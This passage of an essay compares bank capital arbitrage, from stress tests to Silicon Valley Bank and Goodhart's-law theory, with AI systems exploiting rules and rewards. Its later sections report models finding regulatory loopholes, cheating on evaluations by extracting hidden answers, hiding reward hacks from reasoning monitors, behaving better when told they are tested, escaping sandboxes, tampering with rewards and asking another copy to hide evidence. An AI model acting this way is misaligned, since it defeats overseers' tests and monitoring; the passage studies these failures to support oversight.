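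According to Barr, the proposed changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would use the industry's own estimates, which banks would have a reason to make more optimistic. The Federal Reserve acknowledged in the proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

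In February 2026 the Federal Reserve kept banks' existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first revise its models in response to public comments. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) dissented again, because the buffers would not reflect banks' current risks. On September 30 the board adopted the reforms by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. From 2028 the board will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two test results. This should roughly halve the usual year-to-year change in the buffer, but if a bank's risk jumps, its buffer will reflect only half of the increase in the first year.

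Both sides can find support in Leitner and Williams. Their main result favors secrecy, but publishing can be better when banks differ a great deal and face a common minimum, as the large American banks do. The banking record supports Barr on gaming, however. German banks short of capital bought the highest-yielding securities within each published risk weight, and there is no obvious reason why large American banks would treat a published loss model differently.

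Barr proposed instead that the Federal Reserve stop using the test to set capital requirements, so that it could vary the scenarios freely and keep the models hidden. Requirements would fit each bank less closely, so he proposed individual add-ons to compensate. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, told Banking Dive that this would abandon the move toward transparency. Individual add-ons would also bring back the subjectivity that banks had complained about before 2020.

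### Silicon Valley Bank

When Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, its capital ratio was well above the minimum, and its supervisor had known about many of its problems for more than a year. The Federal Reserve published its own account seven weeks later in *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*.

The bank served technology companies, which raised a great deal of money from investors in 2020 and 2021. Its assets grew from $71 billion to $211 billion in two years, and it put much of the new money into long-term, government-backed bonds. These bonds had low risk weights because default was very unlikely. But a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth only about $80 per $100 of face value once new bonds pay 4%.

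A bank that says it will hold a bond until it matures can record it at roughly the price it paid. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank held $91 billion of bonds on this basis, with a market value of $76 billion. The $15 billion difference was nearly as much as the bank's entire equity of $16 billion, but its capital ratios did not reflect it. This accounting makes sense for a bank whose depositors leave their money in place, but 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the insured limit, and many of its depositors were connected through the same investors. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the day after.

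Supervisors had anticipated much of this. In November 2021 they told the bank that its planning for a sudden loss of deposits was weak, and in 2022 they rated its governance deficient. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The bank had also repeatedly broken its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 it responded by changing an assumption about how long depositors would stay, which reduced the measured risk but left its bond holdings unchanged. JPMorgan's traders had similarly reduced their measured risk ten years earlier with a new VaR model.

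Supervisors did not issue a finding on how the bank modeled interest-rate risk until November 2022. They planned to lower its rating for this risk, but the bank failed first. They had also started drafting an agreement requiring the bank to fix its weaknesses, but had not finished it seven months later.

So the supervisors had most of the necessary information, although they underestimated how quickly depositors could leave. They also had legal authority to demand changes but were slow to use it, for several reasons given in the review. The bank had grown so fast that it moved from one supervisory team to another, and the new team took time to form its own view. Decisions required broad agreement among staff. Staff also described pressure in the preceding years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's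 assets grew by 37%, while the number of Federal Reserve supervisory staff fell by 3%. This account warrants some caution because Barr oversaw the review and it partly blamed policies adopted under a predecessor, though the dates of the findings are much harder to dispute.

Supervisors would also have found it awkward to act earlier. In 2021 the bank was profitable, its bonds were as safe as any from default, and interest rates were near zero. A supervisor who forced it to sell bonds or raise capital then would have had to defend the decision with a forecast, against managers who could point to a healthy capital ratio.

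A stress test probably would not have helped. The bank's first Federal Reserve test would not have come until 2024, and the standard scenario assumes that interest rates fall in a recession, which would have raised the value of its bonds. The Levy Economics Institute argues that the test still counts the extra income banks earn when rates are high but not the full loss on their older bonds. That extra income is a large part of why the projected fall in capital has shrunk since 2024.

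Congress had tried to deal with slow supervisors once before. Forbearance had made the losses in the savings and loan crisis much larger, and a 1991 law then required supervisors to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital ratio falls. This keeps supervisors from waiting, but only if the ratio falls when a bank is in trouble. Silicon Valley Bank's ratio stayed in the top category until the week it failed, so the law never required anyone to act.

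## What theory says about fixed risk measures under stronger optimization

Regulators have often answered arbitrage by trying to measure risk better, and banks have found the errors in each new measure. We can't tell from that record whether an even better measure would have been enough, or whether any fixed measure fails once somebody searches hard enough. Economists and computer scientists have studied simplified versions of this problem, and their answers depend mostly on what kind of errors the measure makes and what the searcher wants.

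### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that often occur together:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Banking example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best score also chooses a lucky error | The bank that offers a borrower the lowest rate is often the one whose model most underestimates the risk |
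| Extremal | Extreme scores come from conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds | Government-backed bonds are safe in modest amounts, but Silicon Valley Bank bought so many long-term ones that rising interest rates nearly wiped out its equity |
| Causal | The regulator's own action changes the relationship | All banks raise their capital ratios at once by lending less, and the resulting recession makes their existing loans riskier |
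| Adversarial | Someone with different goals acts on the proxy | A bank words a conduit guarantee so that it covers nearly all losses but needs a tenth of the capital |

A more accurate measure reduces the regressional problem, though Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid it entirely. More data can help with the extremal problem if they include extreme conditions. Accuracy helps least against an adversary, who can respond after the regulator has chosen the measure.

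The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* argues that the remedy is to target the thing one cares about instead of something related to it. A thermostat measures the temperature in order to control it, and temperature remains a good measure when used this way. Bank regulators can't do the same because the losses they care about would occur in a future crisis.

### Choosing the best of a thousand

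Suppose that

measured safety = true safety + error

and that true safety and the error are unrelated. Both follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of one point. Someone picks the option with the highest measured safety.

With 10 options, the highest-scoring option scores 2.2 on average. True safety and error vary equally, so each contributes half, or about 1.1. With 1,000 options, the highest score averages 4.6, with 2.3 from true safety and 2.3 from error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this tendency to pick options with errors that raise their scores. It resembles the winner's curse among competing lenders.

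The error grows with the search, but true safety doubles too. The measure exaggerates safety, but higher scores still mean more true safety on average, and a regulator who knew the two spreads could correct this by halving every score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case "benign" in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Among the very highest scores, the correlation between the measure and the goal approaches zero, but the expected value of the goal keeps rising. A more accurate measure also helps: if the error's standard deviation falls to half a point, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options has, on average, 2.9 points of true safety and only 0.7 of error.

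### Rare, very large errors

Errors that follow a bell curve are almost never huge, but a loophole can make a measure wrong by any amount. Suppose one option in 1,000 has a loophole that adds a huge amount to its measured safety, and these loopholes vary so much in size that the option with the largest one always has the highest measured safety. That option is otherwise a random draw, so its true safety averages zero.

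| Options searched | Winner's true safety, bell-curve errors only | Winner's true safety, with loopholes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0 |

When a fixed risk measure has loopholes, searching for options that score well on it improves actual safety at first, but extensive search undoes the gain. Measured safety rises throughout, although an implausibly high score might make someone suspicious.

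Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both columns. An error has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the error is independent of the true value. If its tail is much heavier than the true value's, the expected true value of the options that pass falls back to that of a random choice as the required score rises. If its tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit. Both results describe what happens as the required score grows indefinitely, and don't establish how much search it takes for these effects to appear.

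The favorable result also depends on the error being independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value, but has a standard deviation of two points for options within one point of the average and is always zero for the rest. A very high score then almost always belongs to a middling option with a large error. They give the winner's eventual true value as zero. It actually approaches 1, the top of the middling range, but both values are far below those of the best options. A risk measure that is less reliable for complicated securities than for plain loans has a similar weakness, because the complicated securities will tend to get the best scores.

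El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, offer a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails:

smallest safe fraction ≈ √(1/ρ² − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal across all options. At a correlation of 0.9, one should discard no more than the worse half. At 0.99, one can keep only the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The formula is derived for particular distributions and isn't a general law. Still, Efing found a correlation of only 0.50 between the risk weights of securities and their yield spreads, so even greatly improved bank risk measures would fall far short of these levels.

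*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on how far they optimize, because nobody can tell in advance where more optimization starts to do harm. That uncertainty supports having some limit. The paper also argues that the harmful case is plausibly the default, which is harder to accept because nobody has measured the tails for most tasks. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, programs that score a language model's answers, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails.

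Their main concern was the penalty developers usually apply when they train a language model on such scores. It discourages the model from straying from its original behavior, as measured by KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing an answer that scores over 1,000 because of an error. Training that raises the chance to 1 in 100 adds at least 10 points to the average score, at a divergence of about 0.15. If the model instead has a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of scoring over a million, raising that to 1 in 100,000 adds the same 10 points at a divergence of only 0.0003. If errors have heavy tails, a model can therefore get a high average score while staying almost identical to the original by this measure, and without becoming any more useful.

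Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find such a model. A cap on the score would prevent the problem, but it can also cause harm. For instance, a trading program with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

### When return rises with hidden risk

So far the searcher has sought a high safety score. A bank instead seeks a high return while keeping its measured risk within a limit, and this difference changes the result even without heavy tails.

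Suppose a bank is choosing among assets that have the same risk weight but differ in hidden risk, which the weight misses. Each asset's extra return is its hidden risk plus an unrelated amount with the same spread. The earlier arithmetic then applies with the sign reversed. The highest-returning of 10 assets has hidden risk 1.1 standard deviations above average, and the highest-returning of 1,000 has 2.3. True safety falls from the start and keeps falling as the bank searches more assets. The German banks Efing studied did something close to this when they were short of capital.

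A measure that halves the spread of hidden risk cuts the excess for the best of 1,000 assets from 2.3 to 0.7 times the original standard deviation. Searching a million assets instead would raise it only to 1.1. If errors follow a bell curve, better accuracy therefore lowers the excess by more than the wider search raises it, which is the best theoretical case for Basel II. But the calculation takes the errors as given, whereas under Basel II the banks supplied the estimates and had some control over where the errors fell.

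Errors can also make the safety score itself misleading. When true safety and error follow bell curves but are related, each extra point of measured safety among the top options eventually brings

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of true safety, as Majka and El-Mhamdi show. Here a is the variance of true safety (its standard deviation squared), b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative if the measure flatters unsafe options. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the result is the half point of the first example. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so the safest-looking options are less safe than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that the goal varies more than the error. That is a reasonable assumption for a good measure, but it is hard to check in advance.

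### Proxies that nobody can hack

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) examines when a proxy is safe to optimize regardless of how the search proceeds. It compares policies, which are complete rules for how a system acts in each situation. A proxy is hackable if one policy scores higher on it than another but is worse by the true objective, and unhackable if no such pair exists.

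One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would rather have the two rooms clean. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or skips it, with nothing in between, because no plan that scores higher than another is worse for the owner.

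That changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time, and nothing else, is worth half a point both on the proxy and to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen is worth 0 on the proxy and 1 to the owner, so the same proxy is now hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may follow any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true objective does or give them all the same score. This holds even among only the policies that come close to the best proxy score. If the system is limited to a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. Skalse and colleagues infer that preventing reward hacking means restricting what a system can do or how hard it optimizes, for example with quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options.

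The theorem concerns only whether there is a pair of policies that the score and the true goal rank in opposite orders, and an optimizer may never find such a pair. The definition counts a trivial reversal as much as a disastrous one, and it also counts cases where an excellent policy happens to score badly. Skalse and colleagues note that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning its job, but the definition treats that possibility as a flaw in the dishwashing score. Their proof also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

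*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes another. A reasonable proxy should correlate with the true objective under some ordinary reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse than the reference policy on the true objective. This is closer to what a bank regulator wants to know. The leverage ratio is plainly hackable under the stricter definition, because banks can swap government bonds for riskier loans. But Acosta Smith and colleagues estimated that banks subject to the ratio became less likely to fail even after such swaps, so it is probably not hackable under the newer one.

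### Leaving out something that matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a proxy that measures some things correctly and omits others. Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and limited attention means that their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Starting from a plausible mixture, optimization could go like this:

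| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 each | 6.4 each | 6 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy works at first because the system improves things that were in short supply. Later gains come from sacrificing things that are worth more.

In this example, the omitted qualities cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted quality can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level. They assume that more of every quality is better, that resources are limited, and that going too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, as is typical when each quality brings diminishing returns. The theorem gives no timescale for the decline, and it applies only if the optimizer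 never stops and nobody revises the proxy.

They suggest two remedies. One is to hold the omitted qualities at their current levels, which is difficult if nobody has listed them. The other is to revise the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people revise the proxy, and doesn't waste the resources it takes from the omitted qualities. Similarly, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) notes that people often leave contracts incomplete on purpose because they expect to renegotiate.

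Bank regulators revise their rules, but slowly. The economist Edward Kane described a "regulatory dialectic" in which banks find ways around a rule, regulators respond with a new one, and banks generally adapt faster than regulators. American regulators, for example, abolished their conduit exemption only after the run on conduits.

### The economists' case for crude rules

Economists have their own reasons for preferring a blunt rule to a precise one. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and its workers respond strongly to incentives. Most jobs have several parts. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, they will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on everything else.

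A capital rule can likewise reward the wrong kind of effort. Suppose a bank needs to lower its capital requirement by $1. Lending more safely would cost it 6 cents a year, and revising its risk model would cost 2 cents. Under risk weights, it revises the model. Under a binding leverage ratio, neither step lowers the requirement, so the bank has to shrink or raise more capital. But if revising the model cost 10 cents, the bank would lend more safely under risk weights, which the leverage ratio doesn't reward. A refined measure therefore works best where becoming safer is cheaper than appearing safer. Blum's argument that a leverage ratio gives banks a reason to report honestly is related, since the ratio reduces what a bank can gain by appearing safer.

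Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, consider the cost of enforcement. In one example, a government can either tax Sunday liquor sales or ban them. Suppose each conviction is worth $100 to an inspector and costs $40 to prove. Under the tax, the inspector must also spend $80 to find out whether a shop paid. The total of $120 exceeds the reward, so the inspector doesn't enforce the tax and shops ignore it. Under the ban, anyone can see that a shop is open, so the inspector avoids the $80 cost and enforces the ban.

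If a conviction were worth more than $120, the tax would be enforceable and better than the ban, because it allows the sales that people value most. Below $40, neither rule works. Between those values, the ban is better only because the model assumes that closing every shop is better than letting them all open untaxed.

Glaeser and Shleifer also apply the argument to financial regulation. By their reasoning, a leverage ratio is useful because a breach is easier to prove than an understated probability of default. But they concede that people also work around crude rules. When Mexico restricted its banks' foreign borrowing, the banks borrowed anyway through elaborate swap contracts.

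### Several crude limits or one refined measure

Crude limits can work much better together than alone. In the earlier example, one option in 1,000 had a loophole, and a search of 1,000 options had a 63% chance of finding at least one. If we add a second, cruder limit that one option in 100 can evade, for unrelated reasons, only one option in 100,000 evades both, and the chance of finding one in the same search falls to 1%.

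Requiring each option to pass both limits matters because, if a regulator averaged four measures instead, a loophole worth 1,000 points on one would still add 250 to the average. The protection also depends on how hard somebody searches. Among a million options, about ten would evade both limits, and the search would almost certainly find one.

The limits also have to fail for different reasons, because a second limit that shares the first one's flaw adds little protection. Silicon Valley Bank's risk-based and leverage ratios both looked healthy because they used the same flawed figure for capital.

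Each extra limit also blocks some worthwhile loans. If three unrelated limits each block 10% of them, together they block about 27%. One refined measure is better when its errors are modest, the bank can't influence them, and a supervisor can check the results reasonably soon. Small banks with simple loans come closer to meeting these conditions than large banks do, which may be partly why Haldane and Madouros found the risk-based ratio more informative for small American banks.

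Even where crude limits are better, they may need to be combined with a more refined measure. For example, a leverage ratio needs risk weights alongside it to limit how much banks shift into riskier assets.

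## AI systems that exploit written rules and rewards

Theorems about proxies show how a fixed measure can fail under enough search, but not whether present AI systems search well enough for this to matter. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests this on simulated versions of real regulations and cites Jones's work on capital arbitrage as a precedent.

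They start from the premise that a regulation resembles a reward function. Both list the outcomes that count, with thresholds and exceptions, but leave much of their purpose unstated. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Since this can lead to reward hacking, it might also produce models that exploit flaws in a law.

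### Old rules with the fixes removed

Liu and colleagues built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they took a real regulation with a known loophole and removed the amendments that later closed it. One example is the American law on generic drugs. The maker of a brand-name drug could delay a cheaper competitor for 30 months by suing over a patent, and could sometimes get several delays until a 2003 law limited it to one. The researchers left out the 2003 limit and later fixes to test whether a model would find the abuses that prompted them. Other systems cover airline tickets, insider trading, bankruptcy and the salary cap in American basketball.

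The other 40 are invented. An AI model wrote 20 of them around common types of loophole, and people checked the results. It then rewrote each one as a story set in a fictional world, keeping the same loophole.

The model being trained is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download. It receives the regulation, the points for each outcome and a list of the extra rules, called patches, added so far. In the airline system, a traveler earns one point for each dollar saved and fifty for arriving, and loses points if the airline imposes a penalty. Nobody tells the model to look for loopholes. It writes a plan in plain English, and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions, works out the consequences and adds up the points.

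A plan that breaks a patch or is badly formed gets a reward of zero. For any other plan:

reward = (1 if it beats the best earlier score, otherwise 0.5) + its rank in the group, from 0 to 1

Suppose the best earlier score is 500 and the model writes four plans:

| Plan | Score | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a patch | not counted | 0 | −0.88 |
| Valid | 100 | 0.5 | −0.38 |
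| Valid | 300 | 1.0 | +0.13 |
| Valid | 720 | 2.0 | +1.13 |

Training makes plans like the last two more likely and plans like the first two less likely. Breaking a patch earns the lowest reward, so training reinforces plans that score well while following the letter of the rules. After each round, an AI model writes a new patch against every successful exploit and adds it to the list. The main runs lasted ten rounds.

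### What training added

Liu and colleagues compared the trained model with three ways of searching without training, each allowed the same number of attempts. The table gives the share of known fixes for which each method found a matching loophole:

| Method | Real regulations | Invented systems | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the plans at once | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Keep prompting with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
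| Combine and alter earlier plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the real regulations, 90.85% of the trained model's plans matched a known fix, against 79–84% for the other methods.

The model had most of this ability before training. If every real regulation has ten fixes, as the airline one does, the best untrained search found loopholes for 172 of the 320 fixes, and the trained model found them for 196.

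Training gave no such lead on the invented systems. Liu and colleagues explain that each invented system is built around one planted loophole, so there is little left to find once a method has found it. That is plausible, but the model may also have already learned about the real loopholes, which the researchers took from news reports, forums and policy documents, the kind of text language models are trained on. The additional training may partly have drawn out that information. In the drug example, the model's exploits led first to the 2003 limit, then to a restriction from a 2013 court ruling, and then to reforms that Congress has only debated. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that the model can go beyond the historical record, but those debates are also public, so the model may have learned about the reforms from them.

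A model trained only on the real regulations later found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in the invented systems than models trained on those systems directly. This suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation and that the model had learned something general about finding loopholes. However, the figure comes from the best of several saved stages of training, chosen afterwards, which makes the result look stronger.

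The airline case also shows why such plans are hard to score. One plan combined several well-known tricks, such as booking a longer, cheaper trip and getting off at the connection. It matched nine of the ten fixes, so a single broad plan can earn credit for many loopholes. Gemini 3 Flash also made these judgments. Its verdicts matched the final human ones on 93 of 100 test pairs, although the two people who first labeled the pairs agreed on only 83.

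The trained model might also have exploited quirks of the simulator instead of gaps in the rules. Liu and colleagues tested whether it could predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and it couldn't reliably. This is only partly reassuring, because training can favor plans the simulator overrates even if the model can't predict their scores.

After the same training, four other open models found loopholes for 46–52% of the real fixes, so the behavior isn't limited to one model. However, all four scored lower than the untrained main model. Because their own untrained scores are missing, it is hard to tell how much the training added.

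### Penalties, patches and self-review

Liu and colleagues tested how the size of penalties affects a model's search for loopholes. In a simulated social media system, for example, the penalty is 10 points for a removed post and 100 for a suspended account. They multiplied such penalties by factors from zero to twenty across all the real regulations. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on how many loopholes the model eventually found. A likely reason is that a penalty matters only if a plan triggers it, and the model was learning to write plans that didn't. Similarly, a larger fine for false records would not have stopped banks from offering one-year credit lines.

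Changes to the training didn't help much either. In a test on three of the real regulations, the model trained without safeguards found loopholes for 70% of the fixes. The most effective safeguard, which made the model's plans less varied, reduced this to 57%. The KL penalty that Kwa and colleagues examined left it at 67–73%, whatever the penalty's strength.

The model often refused when asked directly to find weaknesses in the rules, but almost never when the task was to earn a high score. When it reviewed its own exploits, it flagged only 37% of them. It was fairly good at recognizing exploits with an obvious legal or ethical problem, but bad at recognizing those that relied on unclear procedures or on how several rules interacted.

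Liu and colleagues also extended training to 100 rounds on five of the regulations. The model kept finding new loopholes, between 12 and 65 in each regulation. In the drug and credit card systems, later plans often used the same exploit, reworded to comply with the patches. Many patches had addressed the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism. Liu and colleagues conclude that patches and exploits keep evolving in response to each other.

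The detailed results are less bleak. In most of the five systems, scores peaked early and then declined. By the last round, none of the model's plans passed the checks in four systems, and 17% passed in the fifth. Some plans may have failed because they were badly formed, but the patches seem to have blocked most of what the model was writing by then. This took 12 to 58 patches per system, and a real regulator would also have to ask how much honest business those patches blocked.

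Liu and colleagues present the study as evidence that a mechanism exists, not as an estimate of real damage. They did not test the most capable closed models, which outsiders can't download, or institutional defenses such as expert review and monitoring after release. The simulated regulators could only write more rules. They couldn't reject a plan for defeating a rule's purpose, as a bank supervisor sometimes can, so the results are little help in judging how well that power would work.

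### Finding loopholes on request

Other researchers have asked AI systems to find loopholes. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether leading language models could check American tax-reduction strategies, fill in missing parts and devise complete strategies. One model found a strategy that appeared to be new. A single find doesn't show how often models can do this, but it is notable because American tax law fills hundreds of thousands of pages and experienced advisers have been searching it for decades.

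This work is meant to help tax authorities. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, likewise want lawmakers to find gaps before taxpayers do. They note that language models have been unreliable at basic reasoning about statutes, so their approach translates the text of a law into a formal language and uses a separate planning program to search for gaps.

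Liu and colleagues suggest a similar use for their method. A government could train a model against a draft regulation to see what it exploits, with experts checking each result. The model's success on old regulations makes this promising, but a more important test would be a new regulation whose loopholes nobody has written about. A company could run the same search and keep the results to itself.

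### Cheating by frontier models

Evidence that frontier models exploit their scores also comes from tests that don't involve simulated laws. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

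In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

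| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a reliable measure of the model's ability. Counting cheating attempts as failures is reasonable if the aim is to measure honest work, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly. Leaving those attempts out removes several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative.

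Developers see the same behavior during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to pile on disclaimers and caveats, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty.

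By that spring Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included reward hacking and not working at all. Some flawed tasks had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that it knew were open to cheating, to find out how such tasks can affect a model. In later simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. So learning to cheat on ordinary tasks can lead to much worse behavior elsewhere. But all 80 tasks were selected for their flaws, so the experiment doesn't show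 how much harm a few such tasks would do in a large and mostly sound set.

### Penalizing the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often mention in it that they are about to take a shortcut. Developers can use these remarks to catch cheating. They may also be tempted to penalize the model for making them, and Google did this by accident in one training run.

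Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes the run, which was small and not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

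Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, and that hacking itself rose by 26%:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| **Total** | **100** | **126** |

Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement.

This is one small run, but Google compared it with a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

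Like Google, Anthropic has had such accidents. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, notes that a technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function and affected three models. Redwood argues that this makes the models' reasoning a less reliable guide to their intentions.

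### Lower rates in newer tests

Recent results suggest that some developers have made progress. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, began publishing a comparison of frontier models in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test uses 25 scenarios and also counts cases where a model reaches its goal by doing something it shouldn't. In one scenario, a model asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the test 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

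A low rate of cheating in a test is good news only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated 34% of the time. When the instructions also said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same addition lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%.

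METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. This concern is sensible, but it makes any rate of misbehavior, high or low, hard to interpret without knowing how the developer achieved it.

### From simulation to use

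Liu and colleagues' evidence that reinforcement learning leads models to exploit regulations comes entirely from simulation. The evidence that models exploit the way they are scored is much stronger, because several developers have seen it in real training runs and outside testers have seen it in finished models.

Less is known about what models do in ordinary use. Some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR came from monitoring the use of its models inside the company. The incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehavior. In separate tests on coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user had asked for, though it still did so rarely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real outside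 systems, all during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet.

No model in these cases exploited a real regulation without being asked to. Liu and colleagues worry most about developers who train models on results from actual use. For example, if a company rewarded a model for the tax it saved real clients, the tax code would replace the simulated rules, and no researcher would add a patch after each round.

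## Where the comparison between banks and AI systems holds and where it fails

The argument from bank regulation to AI safety rests on four premises:

1. The rule limits a proxy instead of the harm itself.
2. The party under the rule gains by satisfying the proxy as cheaply as possible.
3. That party can search a large number of options.
4. Those who write the rule learn about its gaps late.

All four premises are true of large banks. For AI, each needs testing twice, because there are two optimizers: the AI system, which its developer tries to limit, and the developer, which governments try to limit.

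### Testing the premises

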